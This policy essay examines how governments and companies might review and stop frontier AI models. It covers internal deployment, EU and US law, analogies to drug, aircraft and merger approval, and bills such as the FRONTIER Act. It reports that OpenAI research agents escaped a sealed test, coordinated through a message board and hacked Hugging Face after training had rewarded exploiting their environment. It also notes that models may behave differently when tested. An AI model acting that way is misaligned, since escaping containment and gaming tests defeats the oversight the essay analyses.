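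*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety group Apollo Research, warned that internal use could become the main source of danger. A company's best model may be most valuable for speeding up the company's own AI research. Faster research produces a better model, which speeds up the research again, so the leading company pulls further ahead. It may then release less to keep its advantage. The paper describes two possible disasters. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could gain resources and influence while it worked on its successors, or a company could gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before the public noticed.

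The evidence supports the early steps of this argument much better than the later ones. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and AI does a growing share of their research. But Anthropic and OpenAI were still releasing strong new models in November 2026, so they apparently preferred selling them to keeping them secret. The paper's basic point doesn't depend on companies becoming secretive, since even a few weeks of internal use leave time for an incident.

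### The dispute over Europe's research exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market or in service, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the Act applies when a company plans a sealed test and its agents get out.

The law arguably did not cover the internal model in the Hugging Face attack. The duty to report serious incidents begins when a company places a model on the market, as The Next Web notes, and OpenAI never put this one on the market. An explanatory passage at the start of the Act also excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights.

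Pistillo argues for a wider reading. Under the same passage, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes a developer's "own use". The system would still need a link to Europe, such as staff there who use it or its output. A separate exemption covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo compares this exemption with EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work with small quantities under controlled conditions. A test with tens of thousands of agents, some of which break into another company's servers, is hard to fit into that description.

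The European Commission told MLex that internal use, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, "might" count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". His criticism seems right, because a developer needs to know its duties before it starts a test.

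American laws have similar gaps. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither law defines "extensively". The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced on 23 July, would require reports of certain serious events only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Companies could argue that this excludes incidents like those of July, even though the bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill.

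### A review before internal use

Stix and colleagues propose that companies test whether a model secretly pursues its own goals before letting staff use it. Companies would also decide who may use the model and for what, and set up two bodies to oversee this. Before internal use, the company would write a system card and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was a small step in this direction.

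The difficulty is deciding when internal use begins. Kwon and Casper observe that a model can move gradually from experiments to daily work, without any single moment that counts as deployment. A company could solve much of this problem by choosing moments that are easy to recognise:

- before people outside the training team can use the model
- before the model can change important code or start training runs
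- before anyone tests its hacking ability with the filters off

Even these checks might have come too late for OpenAI's research model. The first note on the message board dates from a training run on 12 May, and agents communicated this way more often as a related model's training continued. Monitoring and network limits therefore have to start during training, and a review before internal use can only confirm that they work.

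A 30-day government review at each of these moments would be too slow, since companies train many versions that they soon discard. A short check by staff who did not build the model, with notice to a government agency for the most capable models, would take much less time and effort. In July, those staff would also have asked whether anyone was monitoring the test.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases, ideally with independent researchers. This would help show whether a fault comes from one badly designed test or from the way a company trains its models. The Hugging Face attack apparently involved both, because OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

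### Open-weight models

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model or stop users from removing its safeguards, but they can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of it. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

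The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is good at programming in general can probably work out much of the information about hacking that was missing from its training data. Removal may work better in narrower fields. AISI found that it was an effective safeguard for open-weight models of proteins, but that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) might undo it. Someone with both the weights and the missing material may be able to restore the ability.

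Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap in hacking ability may be larger, since AISI estimated that two other Chinese models were four to seven months behind. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack.

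The US review framework leaves out open-weight models, for some good reasons. The strongest such model is Chinese, and an American review could delay Ergo without affecting Kimi. Universities and small companies use open models that they can inspect and run on their own computers, and defenders can use them without sending sensitive data to anyone. A model three months behind may also seem to add little danger, because similar abilities are already on sale.

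Releasing an open-weight model can make a real difference to criminals even if closed models already have the same ability, because it lacks the filters, monitoring and developer who can cut off an attacker that come with a closed model. It is also the only kind of release for which a mistake is permanent. If only one kind of model could be reviewed before release, there would be a fair case for choosing open-weight models.

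A sensible compromise would be to review an open-weight model only if it is clearly more capable in a dangerous field than the best model people can already download. A weaker model adds little danger, because nobody can withdraw the stronger one. Most developers would therefore not need a review. Reviewers would have to remove the safeguards and try some fine-tuning themselves, since attackers will do the same, and they would need time to do this before the weights go online. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service for 12 days before it published the weights on 4 November. That would have been long enough for a first round of tests, but Moonshot would have had to be willing to act on the results.

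Governments can't count on foreign developers to cooperate, but they can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to prepare. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders can expect an open-weight model to match it within a few months. The review of the closed model is therefore partly a warning, and agencies could set repair deadlines based on the expected lag. In biology, such a warning is a poor substitute for review because no software update can remove the weakness.

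### When a change should lead to a new review

Reviewers examine a model with particular tools, safeguards and computing power, and any of these can change without new weights. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI repeated the exercises with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that these could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A company that removed such protections after a review could undo much of what the reviewers had relied on. Computing power matters too, and the agents behind the attack had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning.

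AISI itself made this kind of mistake. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Existing rules cover changes made to a model after it is assessed, but they leave the developer to decide which changes are large enough to matter. Under the EU's code of practice, a company must update its Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially. The code lists new tools and more computing power as possible causes. California and New York let each company define when it has "substantially modified" a model. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change looked important enough to report.

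Suppose each monthly update makes a model 4% better at a dangerous task, and the rule requires a new review after a 10% improvement. If the company compares each version with the one before, no single update reaches 10%, yet after 12 updates the model is 60% better. Comparing each version with the last one that reviewers examined would trigger a review at the third update. This takes almost no extra work, because the company runs the same tests and changes only the baseline.

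A practical set of triggers might look like this:

| Change | Leads to a new review | Usually does not |
|---|---|---|
| More training | Dangerous abilities rise clearly above those of the last reviewed version | Corrections to style or facts |
| New tools | The model can act in new ways, such as running code on outside systems or directing other agents | Another file format it can read |
| More computing power | Users can spend more on a task than the testers did | Faster or cheaper answers within the tested limit |
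| Weaker safeguards | The company loosens a filter or exempts a new group of users | A stricter filter or a repair for a jailbreak |
| New evidence | An incident or jailbreak contradicts the earlier findings | An attack that existing safeguards already block |

The new review need only cover what has changed. If a company lets security professionals use a model with fewer filters, testers should examine the hacking risk again but need not repeat the biology tests. Companies should release urgent fixes at once and report them to the reviewers afterwards. Otherwise a known weakness would stay open while the company waited for permission to fix it.

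Companies would still have an incentive to call a change minor. They could publish their criteria in advance and log every update, including those they judged too minor for review. The yearly outside audit could then test a sample of the unreviewed updates, and might catch a company that has classed twenty important changes as minor.

Approvals should probably also expire, perhaps after six months, even if the company changes nothing, because outsiders may find new jailbreaks or better ways to draw out the model's abilities in that time. The company can respond by adding safeguards or restricting access if the model is closed, but a later review of an open-weight model can only result in a warning, because users can add tools and computing power without asking anyone. Reviewers of open-weight models therefore have to test before release for the changes others are likely to make.

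## What do the approval systems for drugs, aircraft and mergers show?

American regulators already review new drugs, airliners and large mergers in advance. A company may not sell a new drug until the government approves it. An aircraft manufacturer also needs approval, but its own employees do part of the checking. Merging companies notify the government, wait, and may then proceed unless it objects. All three systems have produced decades of results, unlike the review of AI models.

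### Drugs: no sale without approval

Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines unless an approval is in effect. The company must submit full reports of its studies on whether the drug is safe and works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then has 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, unless they agree on more time. A missed deadline does not count as approval, so the drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

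The FDA works to targets that it negotiates with the industry. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year, the agency first takes up to 60 days to check that an application for a new kind of drug is complete enough to review. It then aims to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority ones within six. For applications from the 2024 fiscal year, it met these deadlines for 93% of standard applications and 95% of priority ones. A decision can be an approval or a letter listing what the company still has to fix. According to preliminary figures, the FDA approved 68% of that year's standard applications and 76% of the priority ones in the first round of review.

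Drug companies have paid fees towards these reviews since 1992 in return for the deadlines. Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024) found in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* that the median review took 26.6 months before the fees and 9.9 months after 2012. The fees don't explain the whole fall, because Congress also created faster routes for some drugs. But *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, an article for emergency physicians, describes review times falling from 29 months in 1987 to 17 within two years of the 1992 law, before the main "fast track" and "breakthrough" routes existed.

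By the 2025 fiscal year, user fees made up more than 70% of the FDA's budget for human drugs, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*. Unlike a company hiring an auditor, a drug maker cannot choose a more lenient regulator for U.S. approval. But the industry still has a say in how the FDA works, because the two sides renegotiate the terms in private every five years.

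Funding doesn't guarantee enough staff, either. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still short of staff after a mass departure the year before. Access to faster review can also depend on who runs the agency. The FDA awarded 22 vouchers for quicker review to products that matched national priorities, but none after its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) notes that the health department says the pilot is continuing.

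### What faster drug review cost

Patients can die waiting for a good drug when review is slow, or from a bad drug that a hasty review let through. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) tried to compare these harms in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*. They estimated that quicker access under the fee system had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs submitted under the system and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

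That comparison depends heavily on one drug. Merck introduced the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Voluntary reports to the FDA suggest about 1,300 deaths, but most harm from drugs is never reported. Estimates scaled up from the medical records of Californian patients imply between 39,000 and 62,000 deaths. At about 16 years of life lost per death, even 39,000 deaths would mean more than 600,000 years lost, about twice the highest estimate of the years faster review had saved.

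An FDA official dismissed the higher death estimates as the product of a model and its assumptions. A slower review might still have approved Vioxx, so it would be wrong to attribute all of these deaths to the speed of the review. Still, one mistake about a widely used product can cancel out the entire benefit of years of good decisions. This seems at least as likely for AI, where a single model can have hundreds of millions of users.

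Deadlines may also make such mistakes more common. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals clustered just before the FDA's deadlines. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. When Congress shortened the target for standard drugs from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved too, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused it.

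The same paper examined what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high as for other drugs. The odds of a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, were 3.27 times as high. These figures are less conclusive than the finding about timing, because difficult cases may take longer to review and so be approved closer to the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but FDA officials had disputed a related paper in 2008.

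An AI reviewer with 30 days would face similar pressure, and probably more. The FDA can meet its deadline by refusing an application, but the government has no power to refuse a release under Executive Order 14409.

### Aircraft: checks by the manufacturer's own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can fly it, so the plane can't enter service if the FAA doesn't act. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the safety rules. The FAA has no general deadline like the FDA's. It agrees on a plan with the manufacturer for each project, and an application for a large airliner normally expires after five years.

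Congress requires the FAA to have a programme that delegates part of its work checking aircraft to manufacturers, according to Good Morning America's coverage of the Boeing inquiry. At Boeing, employees called "authorized representatives" did this work on the FAA's behalf, so they were checking aircraft that their employer wanted to sell. The advantage is that the engineers who built a system usually understand it better than a visiting official does.

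Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it is one party's account, but its main findings rest on specific events.

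In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS, the 737 Max's automated flight-control system. Federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing kept the result from the FAA, though no rule required the company to share it, according to Business Jet Traveler. In 2016, an authorized representative also raised concerns inside Boeing, but they never reached the FAA and did not lead to adequate design changes.

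The FAA had the power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX, but it lacked some of the facts it needed to use that power well. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, so better information might not have been enough. The House committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, described the plane as "compliant and not safe". An AI model could also be unsafe even if its developer passes the compliance audits that Illinois will require.

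Regulators kept the MAX grounded for about 20 months. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened the FAA's control over it. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the employees who do delegated work, and their supervisors may not interfere with it. Before the agency delegates decisions on critical systems, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

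AI companies already do most of the testing of their own models, but no regulator approves the testers or protects them from their managers. In this respect, AI review today is less strict than the system that approved the flawed 737 MAX. The 2020 reforms to aircraft certification could be adapted to AI fairly easily. For example, a government could require a company to pass on any serious objection from its testers, even if the chief executive had rejected it.

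### Mergers: notice, a wait and a possible objection

The merger system dates from a law of 1976 that took effect two years later, according to Collins (2026), in *Merger Antitrust Law*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes these steps for deals above a certain size:

1. Both companies notify the FTC and the Justice Department, and provide data about their businesses.
2. They wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy. One of the two agencies takes the case.
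3. The agency can end the wait early, let it run out, or ask for more information in a "second request".
4. After a second request, the companies cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and waited again, usually for another 30 days.
5. The agency then drops the case, negotiates conditions, or asks a federal court to stop the deal.

If the agency does nothing, the companies may merge when the waiting period ends. To block the deal, the government has to persuade a court that the deal's effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", as the statute quoted by Mondaq puts it. The companies supply much of the evidence but don't have to prove that the merger is harmless.

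These rules specify when a review period starts and what can extend it, two points that De Mooy found missing from the executive order on AI. The first period starts with a complete filing. The final period starts only when the companies have handed over what the agency asked for, so a slow response delays the deal. The agency cannot extend the final period indefinitely without the companies' agreement or a court order.

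Merger review is also compulsory, unlike the AI review. The Global Legal Post's *Merger Control Law Guide* (2026) calls the American merger system "mandatory and suspensory", meaning companies must file and then wait before they merge.

Facebook's purchase of Instagram illustrates the main weakness of the merger system. Facebook agreed to pay about $1 billion in 2012, and the FTC investigated and let the deal close. Eight years later, the agency sued to undo it. In November 2025, a federal judge ruled against the FTC because it had not shown that Meta, Facebook's new name, held a monopoly at that point. People still disagree about whether the FTC should have objected in 2012, but by the time it sued, the market had changed and the two businesses had spent years integrating. A government that objected to an open-weight model after its release would have even less chance of undoing the release.

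### What silence means

These systems provide three models for AI: required approval, delegated checks under supervision, and notice with a right to object.

| | Drugs: required approval | Aircraft: delegated checks | Mergers: notice and objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the case | The company | The manufacturer, whose staff also do some of the regulator's checks | The government, in court |
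| Time limit | Targets of 6 or 10 months for new kinds of drug, after a 60-day check | No general limit | 30 days, and usually 30 more after a second request |
| If the reviewer does nothing | The drug stays off the market | The plane stays on the ground | The deal may close |
| Main weakness | Delay, and rushed decisions near the deadline | Staff may not pass on bad news | The government may miss a problem and find it hard to act later |

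The rule for what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond matters most when the reviewer is short of staff. If a company needs approval, an overloaded agency delays its product, so the company has a reason to want the agency well funded. This helps explain why drug companies agreed to pay fees. If the company can go ahead unless the agency objects, it may benefit from a weak agency, while the public bears the harm. The European Commission has 36 people in its unit for evaluating models. It would have great difficulty running a system that required approval, but if companies only had to give notice, it might let dangerous models through without examining them.

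A single system can use different rules at different stages. Before testing a new drug on people, a company notifies the FDA and may normally begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The company needs approval later, before it can sell the drug. The lighter rule makes sense for early trials because they involve few people and doctors watch them closely. It would suit the internal use of AI models only if companies could contain them equally well, and the attack on Hugging Face suggests that they cannot yet.

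### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug company can meet the FDA in advance to agree on the design and size of its main trials, and the agency puts the agreement in writing. Once testing has begun, the terms can change only if the company consents in writing or a senior FDA reviewer identifies a substantial scientific problem. The US government and Anthropic could have used a similar agreement before Fable 5's launch. But the terms would be harder to agree on for AI than for drugs, because AI has no settled tests. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

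AI models can also change after release. Drugs do too, to some extent, and the FDA has to approve major changes, for instance to a drug's ingredients. In the 2024 fiscal year, it received 129 applications for new drugs and 3,207 requests concerning changes to manufacturing, about 25 for every new drug. About 1,400 of these changes needed approval before the company could make them, with a target of four months for each decision. The division into major and minor changes is worth copying, but four months is too long for AI models, because a company that improved its model every month would have four updates waiting for the first decision. Customers can also make an AI model more capable after its approval by connecting it to new software, which isn't a concern with drugs.

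AI models also have a much shorter release cycle. In the 2025 fiscal year, the median FDA approval took 8 months for priority drugs and 12 for standard ones. At the rate METR measured, the time horizons of leading AI models would grow almost fivefold even in 8 months, so a model held back that long might be obsolete at launch. By contrast, Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, reports that the FDA's proposed review goals for new drugs in 2028 to 2032 are the same as the current ones.

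Companies release models so often partly because nobody makes them wait, which weakens this objection. If approval were required, they would probably submit fewer models and make larger improvements between them. The delay would still do harm, including to defenders who could have used a better model to repair their software. Nobody has measured that harm for AI even as roughly as Philipson and colleagues did for drugs, so it is hard to tell how long a review is worth waiting for.

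Foreign competition is also a bigger problem for AI approval than for drug approval. A Swiss drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, just as an American one does. Slow review can still push launches abroad. Only 2–3% of new drugs reached the American market first in the 1980s, compared with 60% in 1998, according to the *U.S. Food and Drug Administration* review. But most Americans can't easily get a drug sold only in Europe, whereas anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model in minutes. Required approval for AI is therefore easiest to justify for dangerous abilities that no downloadable model has yet.

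## Who should have the power to stop a release?

In June 2026, the US government took two Anthropic models off the market using export controls, which Congress had written with other products in mind. Debate in Washington has since moved from whether officials should see powerful models before release to whether they should be able to block their release. Supporters of that power disagree about which officials should hold it, on what grounds they could use it, and who could overrule them.

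### What the White House and the companies want

The White House says companies should decide whether to release a model. Executive Order 14409 lets agencies test a model but rules out licensing, and in mid-September Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this. The developer knows its model best and can withdraw it fastest, and a government that wrongly blocks a good model keeps it from people who would use it to repair software.

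The administration has not consistently followed its own stated position, though. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who calls the result a "soft compliance system". In Ji's view, a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. So officials can already stop releases, but there are no published criteria for doing so and no regular appeal process. Before the August meeting on the review framework, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the criteria and for the basis of the controls on Anthropic.

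Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft have argued against early restrictions on models themselves through an alliance that supports open-weight models. In Gao's summary, they argue that open models help competition and defence by giving smaller companies and security teams something to build on, while heavy rules would leave the market to a few closed developers. Their point about competition is strong, but it doesn't address the unusual open-weight model that is more dangerous than anything people can already download. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells chips to companies that run open models.

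OpenAI wants compulsory tests but no government veto. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the order, proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the agency has enough staff and equipment. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks, so that companies followed one set of rules.

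This plan would fix a weakness in the current review, since the public would learn what the government had found. A company that ignored a serious warning would have to do so openly. However, OpenAI's paper also argues that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", yet its plan leaves each release to one company. Khan (2026), in a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluation would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. Under OpenAI's deadline rule, a company would benefit if CAISI remained short of staff.

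OpenAI used to favour a stricter approach. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models and have the power to revoke those licences. The company's position may be changing again. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, written after the attack on Hugging Face, supports "government interventions" to help safety keep up with capabilities, and promises concrete proposals on pace later.

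Anthropic supports more government control over releases than its competitors do. According to Gao, it favors compulsory tests, independent evaluation and a government power to block the deployment of high-risk models. It opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. Dario Amodei argues that AI could change beyond recognition in the years Congress takes to legislate. Anthropic said it weakened its own promise to pause because a careful company would have to stop alone. A government blocking power would help with that problem because it could apply to competitors too.

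Anthropic's experience in June can be read as an argument for or against its position. Depending almost entirely on its details, a statute could have required the government to give reasons and evidence, or given the same officials a firmer legal basis for what they did.

Google, through its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, has proposed an independent body that the industry would support and the federal government would supervise. It would verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models, while Congress updated existing laws to deal with matters such as child safety and copyright. The body would be roughly similar to FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by its members' fees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such a body could pay technical staff more than a government agency can. But FINRA has power over brokers because they have to join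 and it can expel them. A body that only verified voluntary audits could not stop a release by a company that declined to be audited, and the companies that most need an audit are the most likely to decline.

### Licences

A licence puts the burden on the company, which may not release a model until someone approves it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an early and influential case for considering licences. It argued that frontier models need special treatment because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once people have a model, and models spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some means of enforcement. The stronger options it discussed included licences to deploy a model, or even to develop one. It also warned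 that regulation could hold back innovation and that the industry might capture the regulator.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replied the same year in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He objected that nobody can guarantee in advance that people will use a general-purpose model safely, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. Licensing would therefore tend to restrict who may hold the full model. A few companies and governments would have it, everyone else would get a limited version, and the difference in power could itself be dangerous.

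Events since then have partly supported both sides. Models have shown abilities sooner than their developers and testers expected, as Anderljung and colleagues feared. But the government has already shared unpublished rules with the largest developers and helped choose who gets early access, which is close to what worried Howard. Requiring a licence for every frontier model seems hard to justify when there are no settled tests to base it on. The case for licensing is better for a narrow group of models whose release nobody could reverse.

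### Examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that government agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The agencies would publish the levels within six months, and these would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The system would be modeled on the Energy Department's rules for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. The proposal also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in its contractors' factories to inspect weapons during production.

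Permanent examiners would already know a company's systems when a new model arrived, so they would not have to learn everything in a few days. They would also see internal use as well as public releases. METR's team at Anthropic and the assessors at OpenAI do some of this work now, but only at the companies' invitation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that access at OpenAI was narrower than promised. Examiners with legal authority would not have to rely on a company's promises of access.

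GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that companies begin hosting outside assessors without waiting for a law to require it. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

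Banking offers an example of that danger. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems but had not forced it to fix them quickly enough. Examiners can also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, or hope to join them later for a higher salary. Having examiners present makes decisions about stopping a release better informed, but someone must still have the power to stop it and be willing to use that power.

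### The bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require approval before a release.

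U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, an attack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". An emergency order would work as follows:

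1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts for up to 45 days.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, has to show the company the information behind the order, and bears the burden of justifying it.
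4. If the risk remains, the secretary can issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts for up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal.

Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to lift it once they were met. That alone would be a large improvement on June, when officials gave several different accounts of what Anthropic had to do. Congress would receive each order within three days.

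However, a court could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the company asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the secretary took the full 30 days, the final order would come on day 40. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar suspension could begin and end without any court considering whether the evidence supported it. The public might not see the order either, because the bill requires the secretary to publish only final orders, their renewals and decisions to lift an order.

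The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, but they might try to avoid the limit by giving another reason, such as stopping foreign companies from copying a model. Fable 5 might have met the test if the jailbreak unlocked a "cyber weapon", as David Sacks claimed, but almost certainly would not have if it only revealed a few flaws that weaker models could also find. Either way, the hearing would have required the government to show Anthropic its evidence.

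Under the definition, information doesn't count towards a catastrophic risk if people can already get it in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer could not rely on this exception because its competitors' models give the same answers. The definition therefore avoids a problem that recurs in the companies' own rules, such as Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, where the baseline rises automatically with each new release. Lawyers might still argue over what counts as help that "is not publicly available".

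The secretary would learn about dangers mainly from licensed verifiers. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that each very large developer would have to retain a verifier and give it access to the developer's unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. But a developer counts as very large only if it has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A smaller company could train a frontier model and publish its weights without a verifier seeing it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, criticizes it because the government would hear about many incidents, including harmless ones, but could act only on very large dangers.

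The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. In a September letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups argued instead for binding federal standards as a minimum, with states free to add more. The coalition insisted that the government, "not AI companies", must set the standards.

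*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in the Senate. The draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power to give the government or who should run the tests, and had published no text.

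Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A July bill text on Warner's website, apparently the same bill, covers models that show dangerous abilities or "could" be modified to show them (U.S. Senate (2026)), wording that would suit open-weight models. Senator Josh Hawley's bill would put the Energy Department in charge of a compulsory programme for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

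| Proposal | Government's role | What brings a model under it | Appeal or penalty | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing in the department, then federal court | In House committees since 23 July 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Government can block a release | Most advanced abilities, and a judgement that the model is unsafe | Federal court | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
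| Secure A.I. Development Act | NSA gets the weights at least 21 days before release | Abilities that pose a serious risk | Fine of at least $100,000 a day | Introduced |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department tests the model | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Fine of at least $1 million a day | Referred to committee in September 2025 |

Penalties matter because a company can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, and Warner's minimum fine would be less than 0.1% of that. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, or about 7% of that company's daily revenue. It also allows up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, which executives would probably take more seriously than either fine.

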